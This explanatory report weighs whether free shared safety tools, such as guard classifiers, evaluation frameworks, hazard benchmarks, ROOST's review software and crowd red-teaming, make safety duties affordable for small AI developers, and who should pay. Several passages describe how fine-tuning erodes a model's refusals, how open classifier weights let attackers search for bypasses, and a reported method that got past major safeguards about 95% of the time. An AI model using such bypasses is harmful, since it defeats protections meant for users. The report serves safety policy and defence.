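# Shared public safety tools for small AI developers: can they make safety duties affordable, and who should pay?

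## What small developers are expected to do, and which tools they can share

Shared safety tools are programs, models, test sets and research findings that anyone may use for free to test for or block harmful behaviour in an AI product. Government institutes, nonprofits and AI companies publish them. They matter most to small developers, meaning teams of a few people, without dedicated safety or legal staff, that adapt an existing AI model and offer it to users. Under laws, contracts and professional standards, such teams are increasingly expected to test, filter, monitor and document what they release, which is work that large companies give to specialists.

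### How three people can ship a model

Hardly any small developers train a language model from scratch. They start with a base model, a general model that another organisation, the upstream developer, has already trained. Many upstream developers release their models with open weights, which means that anyone may download the parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) and run the model on their own machines. The small developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. Each example pairs a prompt with the desired answer. Anyone who modifies another organisation's model is a downstream developer, whatever their size.

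Fine-tuning is cheap largely because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only small added layers, which often take up no more than a few hundred megabytes. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 98,000 Reddit posts to identify the forum each post came from. The training cost less than $5 and raised accuracy from 41% to 78%. GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, scored 79% on the same test without fine-tuning. The task was easy enough that a random forest, a much older and simpler statistical method, reached 72%, so the example is more useful as evidence about cost than about accuracy.

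Fine-tuning a model also takes less skill than it used to. Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, gave a coding agent instructions to choose the hardware, check the data and submit the training job when a user asks in plain English. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) puts the cost of a full run at $15 to $40 for a model of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

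Many people now adapt existing models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's own count of 151,448 on its site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. Both figures overstate the number of new products because they include compressed copies as well as fine-tuned models, and neither shows how many derivatives come from small teams.

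Upstream developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests and test the refusals before release, but fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new training data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models on general question-and-answer data and found that the models complied with more harmful requests in every case. They think most well-meaning developers are unaware of the effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems. A small team that fine-tunes a model therefore has to test its own version before release, because the upstream developer's results describe the model the team downloaded.

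### The homework chatbot and its six jobs

A hypothetical three-person company fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model into a homework-help chatbot that works in two languages and handles 20,000 messages a day. The company has six safety jobs.

1. Test before release. The team puts harmful and borderline prompts to the fine-tuned model in both languages and counts how often it gives a reply that it should have withheld.
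2. Filter inputs and replies. Software checks each pupil's message before the model answers it, and each answer before the pupil reads it. With one reply per message, that makes 40,000 texts a day.
3. Monitor. Someone watches the live product for changes, such as a jump in blocked messages in one language or a new trick that pupils are passing around.
4. Review flagged cases. A person reads what the filter caught and decides what to do about it. A filter that flagged one message in a hundred would produce 200 cases a day.
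5. Document. The team writes down what the chatbot is for, what data went into it, which tests it passed or failed and where its known weaknesses lie, in a form that a school or a regulator can check.
6. Report serious harms. If a pupil sends an image of child abuse, or the chatbot gives advice that injures someone, the team may have to tell an authority, and perhaps the upstream developer too.

The country, the model and the use determine which of these jobs the law requires. Companies also face expectations from voluntary standards and frameworks. In the survey behind Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, influenced how they work, and 33% named the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The obstacles they cited most were gaps in knowledge (59%), budget (48%) and uncertainty about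 regulation (41%). These figures describe businesses in general, but the homework company is likely to face the same obstacles and have no staff to assign to them.

### Four kinds of shared tool

An evaluation framework is software that runs tests on a model and records and scores the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offers a free one called Inspect. According to the *Inspect* documentation, each test has three parts. A dataset holds the prompts, each with a target answer or guidance for grading. A solver puts each prompt to the model, in the simplest case by sending it once and collecting the reply. A scorer then grades the reply, either by comparing text or by using a second model, called a judge model. Inspect saves a log of every run. It also works with models on a developer's own machine, so the homework company could test its chatbot before putting it online.

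The team doesn't have to write every test itself. The UK AI Security Institute lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run in Inspect. Outside contributors wrote many of them for a collection that the institute set up with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). Few of them will have much to do with homework, since the collection also covers subjects such as coding and cybersecurity.

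A guard classifier is a model that checks whether prompts or replies break a content policy while the product is running. Companies could always train their own, but they had to collect examples of forbidden content, then collect more and retrain whenever the policy changed (Fortune, 2025). A ready-made fixed-taxonomy classifier, trained on a set list of harm categories, removes that work but limits the user to those categories. Newer policy-adaptive classifiers apply a policy that the user writes, with no retraining.

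Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, belongs to the newer type. It has 3 billion parameters and open weights, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card. Ponak explains how a call works in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. The developer supplies the context, the level of strictness, one yes-or-no question, and the text to judge, and the model returns the probability that the answer is yes. The homework company might ask "Does this message suggest that the writer may hurt themselves?" or "Does this reply give instructions for making a weapon?" Each rule needs its own question, so checking 40,000 texts a day against five rules takes 200,000 calls, or a little over two a second on average.

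Writing good questions takes skill, and Ponak found that Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with terse ones. Some ready-written policies are also free. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of rules for products with teenage users, worded for OpenAI's open guard classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard. The developer of a homework chatbot, for example, could use them.

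A hazard benchmark measures how often a model gives harmful replies, using a fixed set of test prompts and a scoring rule. The industry consortium MLCommons runs one called AILuminate, which covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons scores the replies with a group of open safety models that it fine-tuned for the purpose. It then grades the model by comparing the number of replies that break its guidelines with the number from reference models, which are among the best open models of 15 billion parameters or fewer. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot would therefore be compared with models of roughly its own class. According to MLCommons, version 1.0 tests only one prompt and one reply at a time, in English, so it does not cover longer conversations or other languages.

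Community red-teaming fills some of that gap. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail so that its makers can find and fix the failures. In the community version, many volunteers attack the same models and publish what worked. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that the mobile operators' trade association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi opened such a contest for African languages in March 2026 and published the results on 29 July. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* page says that 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks. The organisers removed near-duplicates, had several judge models score each remaining attack, and kept only those that worked repeatedly under controlled conditions.

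About one in ten attacks survived, leaving 4,216 that cover harms such as misinformation, unsafe medical advice and hate speech. A third are in Swahili and about a fifth are in Hausa, so a company whose second language was Hausa would start with about 900 tests that it would have struggled to write itself.

Matched against the six jobs, the four kinds of tool cluster at the technical end.

| Job | Shared tools that serve it | What they supply |
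|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Evaluation frameworks, hazard benchmarks, red-teaming results | Software to run the tests, prompts with a scoring rule, attacks that worked on other models |
| Filter inputs and replies | Guard classifiers | A judgement on each text |
| Monitor | Guard classifiers, in part | Scores to track over time; a person must still notice a change and act on it |
| Review flagged cases | None | |
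| Document | None | Evaluation logs are raw material only |
| Report serious harms | None | |

Free software exists for part of the bottom half, outside the four kinds. ROOST, a nonprofit that builds and collects open safety tools, offers a review console called Coop, which queues flagged content, shows the reviewer the context and records the decision. It can also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announcement argues that smaller platforms often had no real option before, because commercial vendors charge more than they can afford and few have the engineers to build their own system. Coop still needs a human reviewer. Its reporting function handles only child sexual abuse material and files only with the National Center, so a company whose chatbot gave a pupil dangerous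 medical advice would have to work out for itself whom to tell.

### Public goods, and where the label fits badly

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves it intact for everyone else and nobody can shut others out of it, as with street lighting. An open guard classifier comes close. When the homework company downloads Shieldstral, every other team can still download the same file, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use it, including commercially. Vendors of commercial safety products can shut developers out through price, and ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech* says that they sometimes deny small developers access altogether.

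Hidden test prompts fit the definition poorly. MLCommons publishes practice prompts for AILuminate but keeps the prompts behind the official grade secret, because developers who had seen them could tune a model to pass without making it safer in general. This secrecy breaks the second condition by excluding people. The reason for it also bears on the first condition, since a team that trains on a test set makes the scores less reliable for everyone who uses them. Downloading a classifier does not reduce its value to others in this way.

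Computing power is harder to share than model weights. A guard classifier's weights may be free, but the hardware that runs them costs money, and capacity used to check one company's messages can't be used at the same time to check another's. Developers without suitable hardware rent it. Together AI, a cloud service for open models, charges at least $4 for most fine-tuning jobs, then bills by the minute for a dedicated server to run the resulting model. For a chatbot that has to answer at any hour, the server soon costs more than the fine-tuning.

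Some tools are only partly open. The text version of CoPE-B, another classifier in ROOST's collection, has open weights, but the version that also handles images is only for subscribers, as Ponak notes. Users have little reason to pay for a tool that is open to all, so someone else has to maintain it.

### What people disagree about

Much of the debate is about whether these tools work on products their makers have never seen. The makers of a classifier or benchmark don't know the homework chatbot or its pupils, and may not have considered its second language. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a post from the company Mozilla.ai, argues for testing guardrails in the particular language and setting where a developer will use them. An earlier survey by Spisak, Greco and colleagues asked members of the AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities, about the state of safety work in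 2024. Respondents did not trust the benchmarks they had, and better safety tests were their top request. About half of the 110 responses came from large enterprises, so the survey is weak evidence about teams of three.

Supporters and sceptics also differ over how much work remains when the tools are free to download, and whether three people can do it on top of running a young company. A regulator, a court or a school's lawyer may or may not accept a free tool's result as proof that the company did its duty. Someone also has to pay to build these tools and keep them current, whether governments, charitable foundations, upstream developers or the companies that use them.

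## The case that shared tools make safety duties affordable

Supporters of shared tools argue that engineers at different companies keep writing much the same safety software, which a team of three can't afford to write even once. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) was set up to act on this argument, and Mozilla, Hugging Face and several companies that release their own safety models also make it. Most of their evidence comes from online platforms, where staff moderate what users post, and little comes from teams that fine-tune models.

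### Many teams, one set of tools

Juliet Shen worked on products at Snap, Grindr and Google before becoming ROOST's head of product. While planning the organisation, she and her colleagues interviewed people who work in trust and safety, the industry's term for keeping abuse off a platform. Most were frustrated that they had to build crucial tools from scratch at every company. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reports that engineers had often only half finished a tool when their employer moved them to other work.

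Buying the tools has risks too. The startup Smyte scanned uploads for abuse and spam for companies such as GoFundMe. Twitter bought it in 2018 and shut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. The chat platform Discord, one of those customers, had to build a replacement. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built what Discord needed, but each had kept its version private. An open licence would have prevented that loss, because a company can keep running the copy it has downloaded whatever happens to the maker.

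Price is the complaint that affects small developers most directly. In *ROOST*, a Mozilla essay on the launch of the organisation of that name, Surman and Bdeir argue that many startups, nonprofits and governments lack even the basic safety tools that large technology companies have. Jernite, in Hugging Face's launch essay, also titled *ROOST*, partly blames companies that guard safety techniques as a competitive advantage. Jernite also raises problems other than price. Ready-made products may not suit a small project, and buyers who can't see inside a tool can't judge its quality. A team that can read and change a tool's code can at least adapt it to its own project.

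The companies that give away safety models make a similar argument. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) defends user-written policies by noting that the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. OpenAI found that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, and its free teen-safety policies are meant to spare developers some of that work. They cover six risk areas, including dangerous challenges and romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI calls them a starting point and urges developers to adapt them and add other safeguards.

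Tighter regulation would make shared tools more urgent. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. ROOST attributes this underreporting largely to missing tools, and warns that if governments tighten the rules without better tools, "only incumbents can comply". Its explanation is plausible for companies without a safety team, but some providers may simply prefer not to look, and the number of reports isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

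### What sharing saves

The cost argument fits into a short formula. Suppose that N developers all need the same tool, and let:

- F be the cost of building it once
- M be the cost of keeping a shared version working
- c be what each developer spends to install the shared version
- r be the residual work, meaning what each developer must still spend once the tool itself is free

If each of N developers builds its own tool, together they spend N(F + r). If they share one, they spend F + M + N(c + r), because they pay for building and upkeep only once.

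In this example, there are 1,000 developers, and a tool costs $200,000 to build, $2 million to maintain and $10,000 for each installation. These numbers and the two values of r in the table are illustrative.

| Cost per developer | r = $40,000 | r = $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds its own tool | $240,000 | $350,000 |
| All share one tool | about $52,000 | about $162,000 |
| Saving | about $188,000 | about $188,000 |
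| Saving as a share of the original cost | 78% | 54% |

Each developer saves the same dollar amount in both columns, F − c − (F + M)/N, because the saving doesn't depend on r. Sharing removes the cost of building the tool but doesn't reduce the residual work. When r is $40,000, a developer's bill falls from $240,000 to about a fifth of that. When r is $150,000, residual work makes up more than nine-tenths of the remaining bill, and a team of three may still be unable to pay it.

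Under these assumptions, sharing becomes cheaper once 12 developers use the tool. Sharing would still be cheaper even if the estimated costs of building and upkeep were badly wrong. A tool that has to suit everyone will probably cost more to build than one made for a single company, but if the shared version cost $2 million instead of $200,000, each of the 1,000 developers would pay only $1,800 more. F and M therefore matter little to whether a small team can cope, and supporters and sceptics disagree mainly about the size of r.

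The formula treats r as fixed, although a tool can change it. Ready-written policies may save a developer weeks of drafting, while a filter that raises many false alarms creates more cases for a person to review. The formula also assumes that every developer would otherwise have built the tool, but many small teams would have gone without, as ROOST observes. The homework company might otherwise have spent nothing on safety, so using the shared tool would cost it an extra $50,000 for installation and residual work, even if a donor paid for the building and upkeep. In that case, sharing would make its product safer but wouldn't save it any money.

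### The comparison with computer security

Supporters point to computer security as a field that has already gone through this change. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most companies built their own computer security. Free tools then spread, including Snort, which detects network intrusions, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit. Platformer argues that publishing the code of security tools mostly made people safer, because more readers found flaws sooner, repairs spread faster and the low price attracted more users. Publishing the code had seemed reckless at first because attackers could read it too. Surman and Bdeir hope that ROOST can provide the kind of public infrastructure that the Mozilla, Linux and Apache foundations built for an earlier internet.

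The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* puts less weight on price. The coalition, a Linux Foundation project whose first members include Mistral, argues that open source earned its place "not by being free, but by being observable". A small team rarely has time to inspect a classifier or a review console itself, but it benefits when better-staffed users do so and publish what they find.

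Discord's experience supports the claim that users improve the tools they share. Discord wrote Osprey, a tool for investigating abuse, and gave the code to ROOST, where contributors from several organisations reworked it. Discord then adopted the reworked version on its platform. In ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, Discord's head of product policy, Savannah Badalich, credits that version with streamlining the company's investigations. Discord therefore got back a better tool than it gave away, which suggests that large companies have a self-interested reason to contribute.

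The comparison holds better for some tools than for others. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for model weights, among the members' contributions. It prevents a downloaded model file from running hidden code on the user's machine. A homework company and a bank need the same protection, and neither has to write a policy first. Encryption is similar because one fix to a flaw in OpenSSL protects everyone who installs the fix.

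Judgements about content don't transfer so easily. A chatbot for 12-year-olds and a service for adults in crisis need different rules about self-harm, and a correction that improves one could make the other worse. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, stresses that each platform still makes its own policy decisions when it adopts shared software, and ROOST leaves those decisions to the platforms. The security comparison is therefore strongest for the software that moves, stores and displays flagged content, and weaker for the decision about what to flag. Much of that decision belongs to r in the formula.

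### ROOST's record so far

ROOST launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, with money from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. It divides safety work into detection, investigation, review and enforcement. In July 2025, it announced the tools Osprey and Coop. Osprey is mainly for detection and investigation, and Coop is a console for review and enforcement.

Osprey is a rules engine, a program that checks a stream of events, such as new accounts or changed display names, against rules that staff write. ROOST released the first open version in October 2025 and version 1.0 before a public demonstration planned for 1 February 2026. ROOST names Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users.

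The most detailed account comes from Bluesky, a social network that had about 39 million users in September 2025. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes a rule of about 20 lines against accounts that advertise T-shirts. It labels a new account as a spammer if the account comes from a listed high-risk country and uses a known spam domain. Bluesky's analysts used to ask an engineer to program each new rule. With Osprey they write the rules themselves, and their output rose from 13 rules a month to 22. The system processes more than 45 million events a day and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. Early estimates put the saving on data storage at about 70%, or $70,000 a year.

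Those savings depended on Bluesky's engineers, who connected Osprey to the network's event stream, wrote functions specific to Bluesky and built the software that sends each decision back to the moderation console. Bluesky also operates at a much larger scale than a small developer. In an average minute, Osprey handles more events there than the homework chatbot receives messages in a day.

Coop began as a commercial product called Cove, whose customers included the workplace software company Notion. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025. Cove's makers had designed it as a service they ran for customers, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it for organisations to run themselves, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). ROOST released the first open version in February 2026 and version 1.0 on 9 June. The June release has rewritten instructions and a settings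 page for options that previously required direct database access. It also needs less memory, according to Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, an interview with Shen. Each of these changes lowers c, the cost of installation. ROOST's roadmap for late 2026 includes plans to fix memory leaks, simplify upgrades and let Coop run on a single type of database.

One free tool can also help a developer qualify for another. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a free classifier that detects child abuse images nobody has catalogued. OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. ROOST describes Coop as the only free tool that does both. A small company whose users upload pictures could therefore use Coop to qualify for a classifier it otherwise couldn't use.

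The third part of ROOST's work is its Model Community, a collection of open safety models with datasets, demonstrations and regular sessions where developers can ask for help. It began with gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released jointly with ROOST in October 2025. By late 2026 ROOST listed eight models from six organisations. They include general classifiers such as Shieldstral, a suicide-prevention filter from the Canadian research institute Mila, and a Roblox model that finds personal information in text.

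Nobody knows how many small teams use these tools. ROOST counts newsrooms, fan communities, chat apps and nonprofits among Coop's adopters, along with Notion and other large organisations, and says some people run the software without telling anyone. ROOST (2026) logged 2,057 unique copiers of Coop's code up to 13 September 2026, but only 942 unique visitors to the page that hosts it. Automated systems also copy code, which probably explains much of the gap, and a copy may never be used. On 9 November the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of more than 250 open projects, after checking things such as licensing, documentation and privacy. The listing is good evidence that Coop is open, but it gives little indication of how many small teams can run it.

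### Kyodo and the 95% saving

The best-documented small adopter is Kyodo, a messaging platform that started as a passion project and carried more than 700 million messages in two years. Its staff had built their own review system, which could group reports only by user, and they filed every report to the National Center by hand. Their backlog kept growing. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that the company switched fully to Coop within two weeks of first trying it.

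Kyodo runs Coop on rented servers for $260 a month and has a team of six reviewers. In one week the team handled about 5,600 cases, and Coop closed 99 of those automatically by matching known chatbots. Kyodo sent 19 reports to the National Center in under two weeks, and ROOST believes the threats behind them would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be right, but ROOST doesn't say how many reports Kyodo filed under its old system, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

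The money saved is smaller than it first appears. ROOST says the $260 a month is 60% less than the alternatives, which it doesn't name. If that is right, the alternatives cost about $650 a month, and Kyodo saves about $4,700 a year. That is useful to a young company, but it hardly suggests that Kyodo's only other choice was a vendor priced for large firms. The case offers stronger evidence of gains in time and capability, since reviewers can sort cases into queues and reports no longer have to be filed by hand.

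Human review is likely to cost far more than the servers. If each case takes one minute, reviewing 5,600 cases a week takes about 93 hours. At $20 an hour, that is roughly $8,000 a month, or about thirty times the server bill. The review time and the wage are assumptions, and Kyodo may rely partly on volunteers. Even so, Kyodo fits the pattern in the formula, with a low c and a much larger r.

Kyodo also had help that a thousand teams might not get. The installation instructions were incomplete at the time, and members of ROOST's community helped the company find errors and use less storage. ROOST also arranged a working session with the National Center to improve the quality of Kyodo's reports. The chief executive praised the support and recalled that contributors had fixed one problem within two days. Such support is part of M, and it would grow with the number of inexperienced adopters.

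In June 2026 ROOST reported that an adopter it doesn't name, which serves tens of millions of users, estimated a cut of about 95% in its annual safety tooling costs after moving to a Coop installation that it ran itself. In November ROOST described what appears to be the same saving as 95% of "the safety team's costs". That is a much broader claim, since a safety team's costs would normally include salaries, so the June wording is safer to rely on. If tools had made up a fifth of the organisation's safety budget, a 95% cut in tooling costs would have lowered the whole budget by 19%.

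Outsiders can't check the estimate without the organisation's name or a starting figure. The organisation's size also limits what a small developer can infer from it. A company with tens of millions of users may have been paying a vendor large fees that rose with its traffic, and it probably had engineers who could take over running the software. A three-person team has neither a bill that large to cut nor engineers to do that work.

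ROOST published both cases itself, and there is little independent evidence about small teams. The Tech Coalition, the technology industry's child-safety association, reports in *Initiate 2026* that 11 companies tried OpenAI's free moderation tools at its hackathon that year. Most of them worked with gpt-oss-safeguard, and one team experimented with moderating chat. A hackathon can show that engineers can get a tool running with help nearby, but not what the tool costs to operate for a year.

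Kyodo and Bluesky also moderate what people write to one another, while the homework company is responsible for what its own model writes. Coop and a guard classifier could still help it with review and filtering, but neither Coop nor Osprey would test the fine-tuned model before release, and ROOST's roadmap includes no tool that would. The savings at Kyodo and Bluesky therefore don't show what evaluation frameworks and benchmarks cost to use.

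## The case against relying on them: missing context, false assurance, and duties that belong upstream

Opponents of relying on shared tools make two independent arguments. The first is that safety depends on who uses a product and for what, so a general tool can't supply the judgement that a safety duty requires. The second is that the main duty should fall on upstream developers, who are better placed than small developers to prevent harm.

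### What a general tool can't know

The best-known statement of the context argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). Their main example is the phishing email, an ordinary message that might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including honest marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model without the context will help with some misuse and refuse some innocent requests.

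They also mention students who cheat, since a model can't tell whether a task is somebody's homework. The homework company knows, because nearly every request it receives is homework. It has to decide whether its chatbot may write a whole essay or only comment on a draft, and the right answer may differ between an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old revising for an exam. The makers of a general benchmark can't make that decision for the company.

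The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They think models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material because it is harmful however it is used. They apply the argument less strongly to accidents and bias, and they still see some use in red-teaming. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Both positions leave shared tools a clear role in catching content that is wrong in every context, so the dispute is about content that harms some readers and not others.

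*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the safety of a chatbot's reply depends on who receives it. The researchers put health and money questions, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model then scored each reply twice on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile. For highly vulnerable users, the same replies fell from 5 ("safe") when scored for a generic user to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when scored for the person in the profile. For users with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6.

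In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question to see whether the models would give safer answers. They first tried the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, then the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap. The researchers didn't check the judge model against a large set of human ratings, and they trust the direction of the effect more than its exact size. Even so, the result is a problem for any benchmark that scores replies to anonymous prompts, because a reply about cutting calories may be harmless to most pupils but dangerous to one with an eating disorder.

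A safety duty usually takes into account how a model is used. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, compare a funny birthday poem with mental-health advice. The same kind of model can produce both, but the advice calls for much closer scrutiny. They want the upstream developer to test the base model with standard benchmarks, and whoever adapts it to test the new version in its intended setting, using measures suited to that setting. If they are right, a small developer that adapts a model still has to do this second kind of testing, even if the model scores well on a general benchmark.

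Policy-adaptive classifiers only partly solve the problem of missing context. With the classifier described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the homework company can specify that its users are aged 11 to 16. But to tell the classifier that a particular pupil has an eating disorder, the company would have to collect that information, which a school may well forbid.

Narayanan and Kapoor see more promise in reviewing an account's past queries. Someone who reads hundreds of queries from one user has far more to go on than a filter that judges them one at a time. The homework company has those records and the makers of its filter don't, but a person has to find the time to read them. Much of the context argument is therefore about the work that a shared filter still leaves to the developer.

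### When a pass ends the search

Sceptics also worry that a good test result can falsely reassure developers and their customers. A team of three may have a few hours a week for safety. If its chatbot passes a free test, the team has a reason to spend those hours on something else, even though the test covered only the harms its designers had thought of. The team may also show the score to a school that mistakes it for an assessment of the whole product.

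Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI's new safety tools*, a week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, that some feared the release would give companies a false sense of security, mainly because OpenAI had published the weights. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Fortune that publishing them helps attackers as well as defenders because it makes the classifier easier to bypass. An attacker with a copy can have software try hundreds of thousands of prompts in private until one gets through. Nolan added that attacks found on open models sometimes work on closed ones too.

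John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell whom Nolan quoted from VentureBeat, argued that any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that wrote it, and that an industry that adopted OpenAI's would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". Developers can write their own policies, which partly answers this objection. However, the classifier still determines what counts as, say, "encouraging" self-harm, and OpenAI trained it to do so.

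Other experts in the same article defended the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of Britain's Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought determined attackers would succeed anyway. His group had found by chance a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He still thought open tools were useful against people who try less hard. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* adds that outsiders can now study a moderation model already used in major products.

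Mavroudis also pointed out that the classifier would probably help small companies that couldn't train one themselves. For them, the realistic alternative is often no filter, so the free one can be an improvement even though it is far from complete. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger version an accuracy of 46.3% in a test of several policies at once.

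Whether false assurance leaves users worse off depends on what the team would have done without the tool. In a hypothetical case, a free filter catches half of all harmful replies, and its mistakes are independent of the team's.

| Share of harmful replies that the team's own checks catch | With the filter, if the team keeps its checks | With the filter, if the team drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
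| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 65% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% |

Only the team in the bottom row can make its product less safe, by giving up checks that were better than the filter. A small developer without safety staff is more likely to be near the top, which favours the "no filter at all" reply. But the table leaves out the possibility that confidence in the filter may lead such a team to offer the chatbot to younger pupils or for more sensitive subjects. If that doubled the number of harmful replies the model produced, a filter that caught half of them would leave pupils no safer than before.

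### The same blind spot everywhere

The middle column of the table also assumes that the filter and the team's other checks fail on different cases. That assumption may be false if the other checks use AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the one-third expected from random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

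The team also had some models mark the answers of others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it shared the mistake. A small developer that takes all its parts from one model family may face the same problem. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models, so if a developer builds its chatbot on gpt-oss and filters it with gpt-oss-safeguard, the filter may miss the chatbot's mistakes. The evidence is indirect, since Kim and colleagues tested general knowledge, not the recognition of harmful content.

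Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes groups of three models that answered medical questions together. All three models in a group agreed on many of its high-risk errors, and the groups weren't reliably safer than the best single model.

Shared blind spots also let a single attack work across a whole market. If 1,000 products each use a different filter, and each filter independently misses one attack in 20, a given attack works on about 50 products. If all 1,000 use the same filter, the average is still 50, but each attack works on either all of them or none. Attackers reuse and share the attacks that work, so all 1,000 products are exposed to the shared filter's worst failures.

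Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate the danger of having everyone rely on one algorithm. They write mostly about hiring, and one of their main points is that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of applicants without work, however many algorithms employers use. That point doesn't apply to filters, because the number of harmful replies isn't fixed. But they also argue that when a bad outcome traces back to a single algorithm, the fault may be easier to find and remove, and this does apply to filters. As with OpenSSL, one repair could then protect every developer who installs it.

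### Moving the main duty upstream

Someone may think the tools are good and still object to making small developers responsible for the safety work. Upstream developers generally have more money and specialist staff, and they know how they trained the model. If they fix a weakness before release, every product built on the model benefits. A small developer inherits the weaknesses that remain and may have no way to detect them.

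*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, sets out three ways governments in the EU and the UK could address the risks that people create by modifying models. A government can combine these approaches.

| Approach | What it could involve | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Registering, updating documents, testing the modified model, restoring safeguards, reporting incidents | The regulator can act directly against a risky modification | It covers a huge and varied group, many of whom have few resources |
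| Regulate upstream developers | Testing how modifications change the risks, sharing information, vetting customers, limiting modifications | The rules stay focused on a few well-resourced companies | Upstream developers can't foresee every change and may forbid too much |
| Add no new regulation | Clarifying how tort law (the law on compensation for harm) applies, issuing voluntary guidance | It needs little or no new legislation | Victims struggle to prove fault, and developers can ignore guidance |

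The first difficulty with regulating downstream developers directly is how many there are. When the three wrote, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers adapt models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator would need far more staff to monitor so many developers, and those who thought enforcement unlikely might ignore the rules.

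The group is also too varied for one set of rules. It includes hobbyists, academics, start-ups, multinationals and some people who want to cause harm. Compliance costs fall hardest on the smallest developers, some of whom would leave the market or never enter it. Expertise is also scarce. If thousands of firms had to write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), there might not be enough qualified people to write or check them.

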